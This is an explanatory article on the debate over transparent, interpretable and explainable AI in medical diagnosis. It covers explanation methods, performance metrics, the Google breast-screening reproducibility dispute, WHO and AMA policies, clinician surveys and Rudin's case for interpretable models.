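# Calls for transparent and explainable AI in medical diagnosis: the arguments and the evidence

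## Black-box models, interpretable models and explanations

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that uses a patient's images, test results or records to estimate whether the patient has a particular disease. Developers usually build it by fitting a model to a large collection of past cases. Many of these models are so complicated that nobody, including their developers, can follow how a patient's data lead to an answer. Some researchers want hospitals to use only models that a person can follow, some want an explanation with every output, and others care more about proof that the software performs well. People on all sides use the main terms loosely, so an example will help define them.

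### One chest X-ray and what the doctor sees

Suppose a 70-year-old woman comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever. A doctor orders a chest X-ray, and the hospital's software displays "Pneumonia, 87%" beside the image. Researchers or companies have built every kind of display described below.

If the screen shows nothing else, the doctor has a bare prediction. Some products give less detail than a percentage. McNamara, Yi and Lotter (2024), in *The clinician-AI interface*, catalogue image-reading software cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. They sort the predictions into yes-or-no flags, categories such as "high suspicion", and numerical scores. If a model is well calibrated, about 87 of every 100 patients who receive a score of 87% have pneumonia. Researchers can check this only across a group, because any one patient either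 has the disease or does not (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*). Until someone has checked, the doctor cannot safely read 87% as a probability.

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, count a confidence figure like this as a form of explanation. McNamara and colleagues treat it as part of the prediction, which seems more natural because the doctor learns how high the estimate is but not what it is based on.

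Software that gives her only this is a black-box model, meaning that its workings are hidden from its users. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says a model can be a black box because it is too complicated for any person to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret. Deep neural networks, the many-layered models common in image reading, tend to be too complicated. A points score simple enough to work out on paper is still a black box if the company that owns it will not release the points.

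Developers often add a post hoc explanation to a black-box model, using a separate method to explain the output after the model has produced it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) lists 33 explanation methods, most of them post hoc, but doctors see only a few kinds of display.

A heat map, or saliency map, lays colour over the X-ray. In this case the lower part of the right lung is red, marking the area that mattered most to the score according to the method, and the rest of the image stays grey. The map doesn't show the doctor what in that area affected the score, which might be the white haze of infected tissue or the edge of a rib that crosses it. *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence*, a review from March 2026, also notes that these methods pick out a region without identifying which colour, texture or shape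 inside it mattered. Some products instead draw a rectangle around the suspicious area, which Wagner and Schlippe (2026), in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, liken to the marks that human readers make.

A feature attribution suits software that takes in named facts about the patient. Say that the pneumonia model also receives her temperature, oxygen level, age and white-cell count. The display might start from 30%, the average score for patients in that department, and then list these shares:

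- the X-ray: plus 38 points
- a temperature of 39°C: plus 12
- low oxygen: plus 9
- age: plus 3
- a normal white-cell count: minus 5

The total is 87. These shares describe the model's arithmetic, so the 3 points for age do not mean that the woman's age caused a small part of her pneumonia. Rudin makes the general point that explanations in this literature describe how a model works, not how the world works.

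A similar-case explanation shows the doctor the woman's X-ray next to earlier ones that resemble it, each with its known diagnosis, perhaps two of pneumonia and one of heart failure. The doctor can compare them by eye, much as she would think back to her own patients, but she has to work out for herself how the images are alike. A counterfactual explanation shows an altered copy of the woman's X-ray, with the smallest change that would turn the model's answer from pneumonia to no pneumonia. If the haze in the right lung is gone from the altered copy, the haze probably contributed to the model's original answer.

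A language-model explanation gives reasons in ordinary prose, written by a large language model, the type of program behind chatbots. It might read: "Patchy opacity in the right lower lobe, probably pneumonia. Heart size is normal, which makes fluid overload less likely." In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) built a system that learned to write this way from sentences in hospital radiology reports. Such sentences link a finding to its evidence in the image, with details of location, size, severity, certainty and alternative diagnoses. The system's network first predicts the finding and then generates text to go with it. Wagner and Schlippe describe a chatbot version, where doctors can type questions about the image.

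An interpretable model needs no such addition, because its developers have built it so that a person can follow how it gets from the patient's data to its output. Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2026), in *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation*, present a model that first estimates whether the X-ray shows each of 11 findings, including consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material), opacities (hazy white areas) and an enlarged heart. It then derives the diagnosis from those findings alone, using links that a radiologist specified in advance. Consolidation is strongly linked to pneumonia, while opacities are weakly and equally linked to pneumonia, suspected cancer and heart failure. For the woman in the emergency department, the screen might list consolidation at 90%, opacities at 85% and an enlarged heart at 5%, followed by pneumonia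 at 87%. A doctor who sees no consolidation on the image would know to distrust the first step, in which the model estimates the findings.

*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that divides the X-ray into 64 squares, scores each square separately, and averages the scores to reach its answer. The doctor sees a coloured grid that looks very like a heat map. Its colours represent the scores that were averaged, so no second method has to estimate afterwards which parts of the image mattered.

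Neither design is fully interpretable. In the model from Rafferty and colleagues, a deep network still turns pixels into findings, and in MedicalPatchNet, a deep network turns each square into a score. Rudin describes a spectrum, from models in which a person can see how all the variables relate to one another to models with only light constraints on their form. Models at the more interpretable end, such as small decision trees, are easier to build when the data are a short list of facts rather than an image.

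An explanation can also look right but misrepresent how the model reached its output. Faithfulness, which Lago and colleagues call fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation reflects what determined the output. They distinguish it from plausibility, which is how well the explanation matches what a medical expert would expect. For example, X-rays often carry a small "L" or "R" to mark the patient's left or right side. If one hospital's style of marker appeared more often with pneumonia in the training images, a model could learn to use the marker to predict pneumonia. Researchers call such a feature a shortcut because it predicts the answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. For a model that relied on the marker, a heat map highlighting the lung would be plausible but unfaithful, while one highlighting the marker would be faithful but implausible. In an interpretable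 model, the explanation of the visible steps is always faithful because it is the calculation itself.

### Disclosure is a separate matter

In public debate, people often use "transparency" to mean any of these, and also to mean disclosure, which is publishing facts about a system as a whole, such as its training data, code, test results and limits. A disclosure document for the pneumonia software might state that the model learned from 200,000 X-rays taken at two hospitals, that few of the patients were children, and that it missed one case in ten in tests. The doctor can use the document to judge whether the software suits her department, but because it is the same for every patient, she can't use it to find out why this woman scored 87%. For that she needs either an explanation of the single output or an interpretable model, whose steps she can trace for any patient.

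Disclosure, interpretable design and explanation of one output can each exist without the others. A company may publish a deep network's code, training data and parameters, but the network will still be too complicated to follow. Another may sell an interpretable model but keep its rules secret, which makes it a black box to users. Software can also add a heat map to every X-ray, meant to explain its output, even if its maker discloses nothing.

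*Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*, a set of principles that the FDA wrote with its Canadian and British counterparts, treats explainability as one aspect of transparency. It defines transparency as the degree to which appropriate information about a device is clearly communicated to the relevant audiences. That information includes the device's purpose, development and performance, the known ways it fails, and the patient groups that its training data represent poorly. It also includes the device's "logic", meaning how it reached an output, when available. Explainability is the degree to which a person can understand that logic. A manufacturer could therefore supply most of the listed information without explaining any single result.

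### Three roles for the software, and who wants an explanation

The need for an explanation depends on what the software does. As a "second reader", it supports a doctor who also reads the image. In the most common form, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Endoscopic Ultrasound for Pancreatic Disorders*, the doctor makes her diagnosis before seeing the computer's result and may then change her mind. Other products show their result while she is still reading. In breast screening programmes where two radiologists read each mammogram, "second reader" can mean that the software itself serves as the second, independent reader, which is one of the arrangements reviewed in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (January 2026).

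The clinician has the clearest use for an explanation here, because she must decide what to do when the 87% conflicts with her own reading. She can err by accepting a wrong result or by rejecting a correct one. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Researchers often measure both in a vignette study, an experiment in which participants judge written or pictured cases rather than their own patients. Kayser and colleagues ran one online, in which 85 doctors and medical students each judged 80 chest X-rays with AI advice.

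When triage software flags a scan as suspicious, the scan moves up the radiologist's reading list, as *Applying queueing theory to evaluate wait-time-savings of triage algorithms* describes. McNamara and colleagues note that products in the FDA's triage category give a yes-or-no flag and do not mark the image. The radiologist will read the scan in any case, so she may have little need for an explanation at that point. A patient whose scan was not flagged, and who waited longer for treatment, may want an explanation afterwards. Some screening programmes have tried a stronger form of triage, in which the software's result determines how many radiologists read a mammogram, if any. When no radiologist reads it, the software makes the decision autonomously.

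Some diagnostic software issues a result without a clinician reading the image. McNamara and colleagues cite a system used in primary care offices to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. A family doctor who does not normally read retinal photographs may learn little from a heat map of one. The patient may want a plain explanation of why the clinic is sending her to an eye specialist. A regulator has to decide whether the software can work without supervision before any patient arrives, which requires evidence about the whole system more than explanations of individual results.

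Developers want explanations in every role, but for their own purpose. Lago and colleagues observe that a developer looks for causes she can act on. If a model does badly for one group of patients because the training data contained too few of them, she can collect more data on them. A doctor using the model cannot retrain it and can only decide whether to use its output.

### Sensitivity, specificity and external validation

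Users need to know how often a model is right, whether or not it comes with explanations. Suppose the pneumonia software scores 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The hospital sets it to flag everyone with a score of 15% or more, a low cut-off chosen to miss few cases.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 180 | 270 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 720 | 730 |
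| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the software flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. The chance that a flagged patient has pneumonia is a separate figure, here 90 in 270, or one in three. (The woman with a score of 87% is near the top of the flagged group, and most of the others scored far lower.) Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the software classifies correctly, here 81%. Software that never flagged anybody would be 90% accurate on the same patients but find no pneumonia, so accuracy alone is a poor guide when a disease is uncommon.

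A higher cut-off would produce fewer false alarms and more missed cases. Researchers often compare models using the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which summarises performance across all possible cut-offs. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every patient with the disease scored higher than every patient without it.

All these figures depend on who the patients were. Developers usually hold back part of their own data for testing, which *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* calls internal validation. External validation tests the model on patients from places or times not used to build it. Riley and colleagues stress that testers must apply the model without refitting it to the new data, and that the new patients should resemble those the hospital intends to use it for.

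A model's results can change from one place to another. In a clinic where only 20 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, the same sensitivity and specificity would give 18 correct flags and 196 false ones, so only about one in twelve flagged patients would have the disease. Sensitivity and specificity may also fall because the new hospital has different scanners or sicker patients. A model that used the first hospital's side marker as a shortcut could do well on held-back images from that hospital, which carry the same marker, but fail on images from a hospital that marks its X-rays differently.

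## Who has called for transparency, and how the public debate has gone

People who call for transparency in medical AI have asked for four different things:

- publish the code and data behind a model
- publish its test results and known limits
- use interpretable models
- explain each output

People calling for transparency have often used the same words for different demands. Some want code, data, results or limits published so that outsiders can check a system. Others want interpretable models or explanations for the person looking at one patient's result. Press reports have sometimes added to the confusion.

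Rudin asked developers to build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions and to stop adding explanations to black boxes. Her paper first circulated in 2018, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2019. Her position conflicted with that of many of those who later asked for "explainable" medical AI.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, took nearly the opposite view on Twitter in February 2020. He asked readers to suppose they had cancer and could choose between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and a black-box AI surgeon that cures 90% but cannot explain how it works. He then asked whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

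Most people would probably say no, but the example takes both cure rates as given. A real hospital would need somebody to measure them on patients like its own, so a reader who accepts Hinton's point still has reason to demand published test results. The example also leaves out an interpretable AI surgeon, which might do just as well. And its machine does the whole job, while most diagnostic software gives advice that a doctor must accept or reject for one patient at a time. An average success rate helps the doctor less with that decision.

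Hinton's record is a reason to ask for the measurements. In 2016 he said that hospitals no longer needed to train radiologists, because deep learning would soon outperform them. The Decoder reports that he later told the *New York Times* he had been too quick and had focused too narrowly on image analysis.

### Google's breast-screening model

The best-documented dispute was about whether outsiders could check such measurements. In January 2020, researchers at Google Health reported in *Nature* that their model was better than six radiologists at finding cancer on mammograms, according to Tech Monitor. Benjamin Haibe-Kains, a scientist at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, told the magazine that the paper had excited him, but he could not find the code or the model.

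That October, *Nature* published a letter of protest, *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, 2020), which argued that the missing methods and code undermined the study's scientific value. Google's system combined three neural networks, and the letter noted that Google's paper did not give the learning rate, which sets how much a network changes at each step of its training, for two of them. The paper also left out the settings for augmentation, in which developers randomly alter training images (by flipping or rotating them, for example) to give the network more variety. Such details can change how well a model performs. Haibe-Kains told Tech Monitor that rebuilding the model from the published description would take at least six months, and that nobody could be sure the result was close to the original.

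The letter's signatories wanted Google to share the training code, the fitted model and the data. If privacy or licensing prevented Google from sharing the data, they wanted the model's predictions together with the correct answers. If that was also impossible, they wanted Google to let some trained, independent investigators see the data and verify the analysis.

Each of these would allow a different check. An outsider could recalculate the sensitivity and specificity of the pneumonia software described earlier from its predictions and the correct answers. She would need the fitted model, or at least access to a working copy, to test whether the software works at another hospital. She would need the code to find out whether the developers made a mistake in training.

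The signatories also wanted others to be able to check the work. John Quackenbush, one of them, said that clinical methods need a high level of confidence before anyone uses them with patients, and that this requires models, code and data for independent validation, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. UHN, the Toronto hospital network where Haibe-Kains works, warned that a model suited to one institution may not suit another, so secrecy could lead to unwarranted clinical trials. The signatories did not ask Google in the letter to explain why the model had flagged a particular woman's mammogram, so Google could have granted every request and still had a black-box model.

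Google gave several reasons for refusing. The original paper said that the training code depended heavily on internal tools and hardware, and that the two main datasets were under licence. In their reply to the letter, quoted in Tech Monitor, the Google researchers said that people proficient in deep learning could already learn from the published description. They added that regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, and that releasing a device without oversight could lead to misuse while questions of liability remained open. They also said that medical technology must be commercially sustainable, and that a model's learned parameters might expose information about its training data.

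Haibe-Kains and his co-signatories had already answered Google's point about internal tools. They said Google could publish its code even if it would not run elsewhere, with small artificial examples to show how it processed the data. On privacy, they pointed to differential privacy, techniques that limit how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. The risk of misuse is a reason to restrict a working model but a weak reason to withhold the training code. None of Google's reasons rules out access for a few independent investigators.

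The commercial reason is harder to answer. Wael Elrifai, whose team at Hitachi Vantara builds AI systems for companies, told Tech Monitor that the model had probably cost many millions of dollars and that Google would want some of that back. He still sided with the academics, saying that a paper nobody can reproduce is "just marketing". Haibe-Kains accepted that a company may announce a product without disclosing the full details, provided it does not present the announcement as research. On that view, the dispute was about what a scientific journal should require, and a hospital that wanted to buy the software would have to negotiate its own terms.

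Press reports did not always make clear what the critics were requesting. VentureBeat's *Google's breast cancer-predicting AI research is useless without transparency, critics say* wrongly described the missing hyperparameters as the variables that the model used to make its predictions. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before or during training. A reader could easily think that Google knew which features of a mammogram pointed to cancer and was keeping them secret. Tech Monitor made the distinction clearer by quoting Adam Leon Smith, an AI consultant, who said that knowing why a system "did what it just did" is a separate aspect of transparency and was still an unsolved problem for many deep networks. Harvard AIM's *AI is wrestling with a replication crisis* quotes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, which attributed the letter to 31 scientists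 and accurately gave their complaint as the lack of information about the code and how Google had tested it.

Researchers still differ over how much to release. *Data reuse enables cost-efficient randomized trials of medical AI models* (2025) links to public code and parameters for a set of breast cancer models but withholds the patient data, citing privacy. *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026), which concerns treatment rather than diagnosis, states that its complete code is proprietary. Academic researchers may request the model and parts of the code, which the owners will consider case by case. Two papers are too few to establish which practice is more common, but the second shows that a refusal like Google's is still possible six years later.

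### The World Health Organization's guidance

The World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidance on the ethics of AI for health in June 2021. One of its six principles covers transparency, explainability and intelligibility. WHO asked developers to publish or document enough information about a system, including its limitations, before anyone uses it. It also asked them to make the system explainable, as far as the person receiving the explanation can follow.

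Grouping the demands under one heading made them easy to conflate. Scientific American's *The Question Medical AI Can't Answer*, an opinion piece responding to the guidance, first defines transparency as how easily an algorithm, its workings and its code can be understood. It then expresses regret that companies protect their code as intellectual property, and calls for rigorous validation and for software that can answer "why?" as a human consultant would. It ends by adopting Rudin's position that a model too complex for its own developer to understand is probably unsuitable for health care.

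The piece presents explanation as mainly a matter of developers' priorities. Its example is MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on antibiotics and could retrace its steps when a doctor asked for a reason. But those steps were readable because people had written MYCIN's rules in medical terms. A deep network learns its own internal features from data, and many of them match no term a doctor would use. If developers put more effort into recording its calculations, the record would be longer but not necessarily easier to understand.

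The same summer, Babic and colleagues argued in *Science* against requiring explanations for black-box models, saying that such explanations give a false impression of understanding. HealthExec covered the paper in *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, and Ghassemi and colleagues published a related critique later in 2021. By then, some respected researchers wanted explanations, others wanted interpretable models instead, and others mainly wanted proof of performance.

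### The American Medical Association's policies

In June 2025, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors in the United States, adopted a policy on explainable AI, described in *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025). They want clinical AI tools to be explainable as a rule and to come with data on safety and efficacy. Exceptions should be rare and justified, and an unexplainable tool would still need that data before hospitals adopted it or regulators approved it.

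That position strongly favours explanation but does not ban black boxes. The delegates also said explainability must not replace other evidence of safety and efficacy, such as randomised trials. The AI surgeon in Hinton's example could apply for an exception, but only with evidence for its 90% cure rate.

Under the policy, a device counts as explainable only if it explains its output in a way that a qualified human can interpret and act on. An independent body, such as a regulator or a medical specialty society, should decide whether a device meets this standard, rather than its developer. The delegates accepted that companies' intellectual property deserves some protection, but held that companies should not be able to use it as a reason to refuse an explanation.

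The definition does not expressly require an explanation to be faithful to the model. A doctor might therefore be able to interpret and act on a heat map that highlights the lung even if the model had relied on the marker at the edge of the X-ray. An independent assessor could catch the mismatch only by testing for it. The definition also doesn't specify whether a tool should be interpretable from the start or may be a black box with a post hoc explanation. Rudin considers this the most important choice.

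*AMA adopts new policy aimed at ensuring transparency in AI tools*, an AMA press release, gives the reasoning of the council whose report led to the policy. The council argued that when an algorithm cannot be explained, the clinician's training and expertise are removed from the decision. The clinician may feel compelled to act on information without knowing where it came from or being able to judge whether it is right. The council also cited patients' right to transparency and autonomy. As Robeznieks notes, the council conceded in its report that "the concept of explainability is hard to explain", and the delegates asked the AMA to help produce a list of definitions.

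HealthLeaders wrote that an explainable AI should be able to cite sources or back up its decisions with data that clinicians can review. That standard suits a chatbot that searches the medical literature, but a model that reads X-rays has no sources to cite, and a doctor could review plenty of data about it without learning how it reached a particular result. In Becker's Hospital Review, *AMA adopts new AI policy* said that the policy "requires" AI tools to be explainable. The AMA can lobby for such a requirement but cannot impose one on manufacturers.

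A year later, the AMA moved closer to the HealthLeaders version. Henry (2026), in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*, reports that delegates in June 2026 again backed transparency and explainability in software that supports clinical decisions. This time they said the information doctors need may include the sources behind a recommendation and a grading of the medical evidence. A doctor could use that information to check whether good trials support the recommendation, but would still not know why the software chose it for a particular patient.

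For software that acts with little or no supervision, including in diagnosis, the delegates instead want laws requiring transparent, auditable data on safety and efficacy, and they want the treating physician to direct the software's use. The AMA's sharpest criticism of black boxes that month came when its chief executive, John Whyte, spoke about health plans that use algorithms to deny or delay care. He said that AI "should never function as an unaccountable black box". The delegates want those plans to give doctors and patients the clinical logic, sources and version history behind a refusal.

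The main demands in these interventions compare as follows. Hinton made none of them.

| | Code and data | Test results and limits | Interpretable models | Explanation of each output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rudin, 2019 | | | Yes | Opposed for black-box models in high-stakes decisions |
| Haibe-Kains and colleagues, 2020 | Yes | Predictions and correct answers, if the data must stay private | | |
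| WHO, 2021 | | Yes | | Yes, suited to the listener |
| Scientific American opinion piece | Yes | Yes | Preferred | Yes |
| AMA, 2025 | | Yes, for every tool | | Yes, with rare exceptions |
| AMA, 2026, as reported by Henry | | Yes, for autonomous tools | | Yes, including graded evidence where relevant |

Commentators were still divided in the second half of 2026. In August, Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) covered an experiment on skin disease in which written explanations made lay people more likely to follow wrong advice. In October, Potarazu (2026), in *For doctors and patients the issue is not what the diagnosis is*, insisted that medicine needs a justification for each conclusion as well as an answer. He was writing largely about chatbots, which easily produce plausible reasons. He wants reasoning about the particular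 patient, including facts the chatbot may never have received, and not just an account of how the software produced its output.

### What clinicians say they want

Official statements and opinion pieces may not reflect what most clinicians would ask for. Some recent surveys suggest that clinicians most want proof of safety and effectiveness, although the survey evidence is weaker than it appears.

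The AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* collected answers from 1,692 physicians in January and February. The factors they most often called important for helping them adopt AI were validation of safety and efficacy (88%) and data privacy assurances (86%). They most often named clinical evidence and implementation guides as helpful for assessing AI tools, and one of their top priorities for regulators was monitoring how well products perform after they reach the market. These answers are consistent with a demand for real-world results.

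The survey's percentages record how many physicians called each factor important, so they do not show that physicians would give up explanations to get validation. The same physician could want both. The questions also covered AI of every kind, and a physician thinking of a program that drafts notes has little reason to ask for an explanation such as a heat map. Only 17% of respondents used AI to assist with diagnosis, compared with 39% who used it to summarise research and standards of care.

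A larger survey by the publisher Elsevier, reported in *Clinicians embrace AI tools, but hospitals lag on training, governance* (Rai, 2026), drew responses from 2,757 doctors and nurses in 118 countries between December 2025 and February 2026. Only 37% called AI tools trustworthy, though 49% used them for work. Clinicians in the United States (19%) and the United Kingdom (21%) were among the least likely to trust the tools, compared with 54% in Japan. Low trust could come from a lack of explanations, a lack of test results or bad experiences with chatbots, and the survey figures don't distinguish between these causes.

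In China, City News Service's *Rx for Medical AI* describes a 2025 survey of 5,000 doctors, 83% of whom agreed that AI is a powerful assistant but that doctors should make the final decisions on diagnosis and treatment. Li Zheng, the lead researcher, lists four hurdles that AI must clear before it enters diagnosis, treatment or hospital workflows: clinical validation, access to hospital systems, responsibility for errors and management procedures. Li is a vice president of Gooddr, the online platform for physicians that hosted the survey.

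## The case against black boxes in high-stakes decisions

Many physicians in the AMA survey may want explanations as well as proof of performance. Rudin argues that they can usually have both, because developers who put in the effort can build an interpretable model that performs as well as a black box. She suggests that governments could prohibit black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. This rule is milder than the title of her paper, since it allows a black box that outperforms every interpretable model.

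### The steps of Rudin's argument

Rudin uses "explanation" mainly to mean a second, simpler model that reproduces most of the black box's outputs. Suppose a developer explains the pneumonia network with a short rule that flags any patient with a temperature above 38.5°C and low oxygen. If the rule agreed with the network for every possible patient, the hospital could replace the network with the rule. So if the hospital still needs the network, the rule must be wrong about the network's output for some patients.

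An explanation that matches a model's output in every case can still be unfaithful, because it might use different facts from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use age and criminal history, which correlate with race, without using race itself. In a hospital, a rule based on whether a patient lives in a nursing home could reproduce the outputs of a model given only the patient's age.

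This step is close to a proof when an explanation imitates the whole model, but it is weaker against explanations that claim less. If a developer erases the haze from the woman's X-ray and her score falls from 87% to 20%, that is a fact about the network, although it leaves most of the network's working unexplained. Rudin objects that heat maps leave out too much. In one of her examples, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same on a photograph of a dog. Maps for pneumonia and heart failure could both colour the woman's right lung, and a developer who showed only the map for the correct answer would hide this overlap. Her objection to counterfactual explanations mostly concerns loans, where an applicant needs to know which change would be easiest to make. It matters less in diagnosis, because the doctor wants to know what the model responded to, not what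 the patient should change.

Rudin then argues that partly wrong explanations mislead people. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. She concludes that users cannot trust the explanations, and so cannot trust the black box either. The second conclusion does not follow, because a hospital can test the network's answers on thousands of patients without using the explanations. The first conclusion is stronger. Doctors use many tests that are wrong one time in ten, but they usually know the error rate and can order another test. A doctor looking at an explanation seldom knows how often that kind of explanation is wrong, and nothing on the screen marks the wrong ones. Rudin would rather call such explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

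Rudin also argues that secrecy and complexity hide errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant, and she calculates that if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain an error (about 73%, or 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, if the errors are independent). The score also ignores how serious the current crime is, and she suspects that many judges don't know this. A doctor could face the same difficulty if the woman with the cough takes drugs that suppress her immune system. The doctor can see whether a points score includes the drugs and adjust her own judgement if it doesn't, but with a black box she may count them twice or not at all.

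During the 2018 California wildfires, Google displayed air-quality ratings from a company's proprietary model. The model rated the air as good while people were finding ash on their cars, and outsiders could not find out why. Rudin notes that a company can profit from selling predictions without being responsible for the quality of each one. It also has a reason to make its model complicated, since competitors could easily copy a short one.

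These cases involve different faults, which need different remedies. COMPAS, judging by its documentation, would be interpretable if its owner published it, so disclosure would be enough. People could still make typing errors when entering the 130 inputs to a published formula. Only a model that is too complicated to follow needs to be replaced with a different kind of model. Rudin also concedes that even a post hoc explanation would have revealed that a chest X-ray network relied on the word "portable" in the image, which suggests that such methods can at least help developers.

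Rudin's last premise is that developers need not give up accuracy to avoid black boxes. Without it, her proposed rule would achieve little, because if black boxes were nearly always more accurate, nearly all of them would be exempt. She criticises a widely copied chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. She points out that the chart is not based on data and that its axes have no units. She says she has worked on numerous applications in healthcare, criminal justice, energy and finance without finding a high-stakes decision that required a complete black box.

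The rule would be hard to apply because Rudin does not set a margin for "the same level of performance", and small tests can't settle the matter. In a test with 100 pneumonia patients, a measured sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of about six points either way, so an interpretable model that scored 87% might be just as good. Building the interpretable model also takes experts in the disease and analysts with training that many organisations lack. Rudin thinks the effort is worthwhile where mistakes are serious. She suggests paying the creators a lump sum and releasing the model to the public, and she accepts that too broad a rule could drive companies away from useful work. Her weaker proposal is that anyone who introduces a black box should have to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This would at least show buyers how much accuracy they gain by accepting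 a black box.

### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin's technical argument is based on how many good models a set of data allows, not on a claim that nature is simple. The statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

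*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all the models whose training loss is below a threshold. The loss is the measure of error that training tries to reduce. If f* is the best model and ε is the tolerance, a model f belongs to the set when

Loss(f) ≤ Loss(f*) + ε

The analyst can choose ε as a fixed amount or as a percentage of the best model's loss. If the best pneumonia model misclassifies 10% of the training cases and ε is one percentage point, the set includes every model that misclassifies at most 11%.

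Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains why the set of about equally good models is often large. In a noisy problem, patients with identical recorded facts have different outcomes. Two 70-year-olds may have the same temperature, oxygen level and white-cell count, yet only one has pneumonia, and no model using only those facts can get both right. Noise makes complicated models do worse on new patients, so the analyst has to restrict the search to simpler models, a larger fraction of which are about equally good.

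The rest of the argument represents every possible model as a point in space, with similar models close together. The good models fill a region called the Rashomon set. If the region is large, it contains a ball, which is a good model together with every model within a certain distance of it. The model at the centre might plot the risk of pneumonia against age as a curve with many bends. A model with a smoother curve will be nearby, and if the ball is wide enough to include it, that model is also good. If four such balls fit without overlapping, the region contains at least four simpler models. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out assumptions under which simpler models provably exist in the Rashomon set.

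According to Rudin, the argument holds only if there is enough noise to produce many good models and the simpler kind of model can approximate the complicated kind well. A developer can't see this set of good models, called the Rashomon set, directly, but *Interpretable Machine Learning* gives a rule of thumb. She can train several very different types of model on the same data, such as a neural network, a random forest (which combines many decision trees) and a logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs and turns the total into a probability). If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and an accurate simple model may exist.

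It may still be hard to find. To build a short list of rules, the developer looks for the model that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of each extra rule. With λ at 0.01, a rule earns its place only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The number of possible lists is so large that a computer cannot simply try them all, although Rudin describes a program called CORELS that found the best list for one Florida dataset in under a minute. Doctors have written hundreds of points scores by hand, and one of her collaborators spent months adding, removing and rounding variables for a score before a similar program helped him.

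The theory also doesn't guarantee a model that a doctor can follow. A curve with fewer bends is mathematically simpler, but a model that combines 50 such curves could still be too complex to understand. Models that are equally accurate overall can also disagree about a single patient. One might give the woman in the emergency department 87% and another 40%, and the doctor couldn't tell which is right by reading both models. Rudin sees the choice among models as an advantage because an expert can pick the one that makes the most sense to them, though she notes that other researchers in the field disagree.

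Breiman thought simple models were less accurate, and gave decision trees an A+ for interpretability but a B for prediction. Rudin replies that he was judging linear models and the trees that a 1984 program could find. Computers can now search for much better trees. In a linear model, risk must rise or fall by the same amount for every extra year of age, but an additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the results. A doctor can look at the curve for age and see, for example, that the risk stays flat until 50 and then climbs.

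The argument for interpretable models works best for tables of facts about patients. Rudin says that complicated neural networks dominate image recognition and language, which she regards as problems without noise. If a photograph contains a chair, it always contains a chair. Medical images don't fit this description neatly. A biopsy can confirm a cancer that is ambiguous on a mammogram, so two nearly identical mammograms could have different correct answers, which would count as noise in her sense. The greater obstacle is that a short formula based on individual pixels is unlikely to come close to the accuracy of a deep network. For images, the case for interpretable models therefore has to rest on how well particular models have performed.

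### Comparisons of accuracy

Rudin gives these comparisons between interpretable models and more complicated or secret ones:

| Task | Interpretable model | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting type 2 diabetes from insurance claims | Logistic regression | Deep neural networks | Identical performance |
| Predicting arrest within two years in Broward County, Florida | Three rules using age, sex and past offences | COMPAS | Similar rates of true and false positives and negatives |
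| Predicting credit default in a 2018 competition | Additive model | Black boxes with explanations | No difference |
| Predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid | Simpler models | More complex algorithms | At most 1% apart on a fixed dataset |

Only the first of these concerns medicine. The Florida result is also weaker than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS from surveys without using machine learning. Three rules could match COMPAS and still be less accurate than the best complicated model, although Rudin adds that standard machine-learning tools and interpretable ones are about equally accurate at this task.

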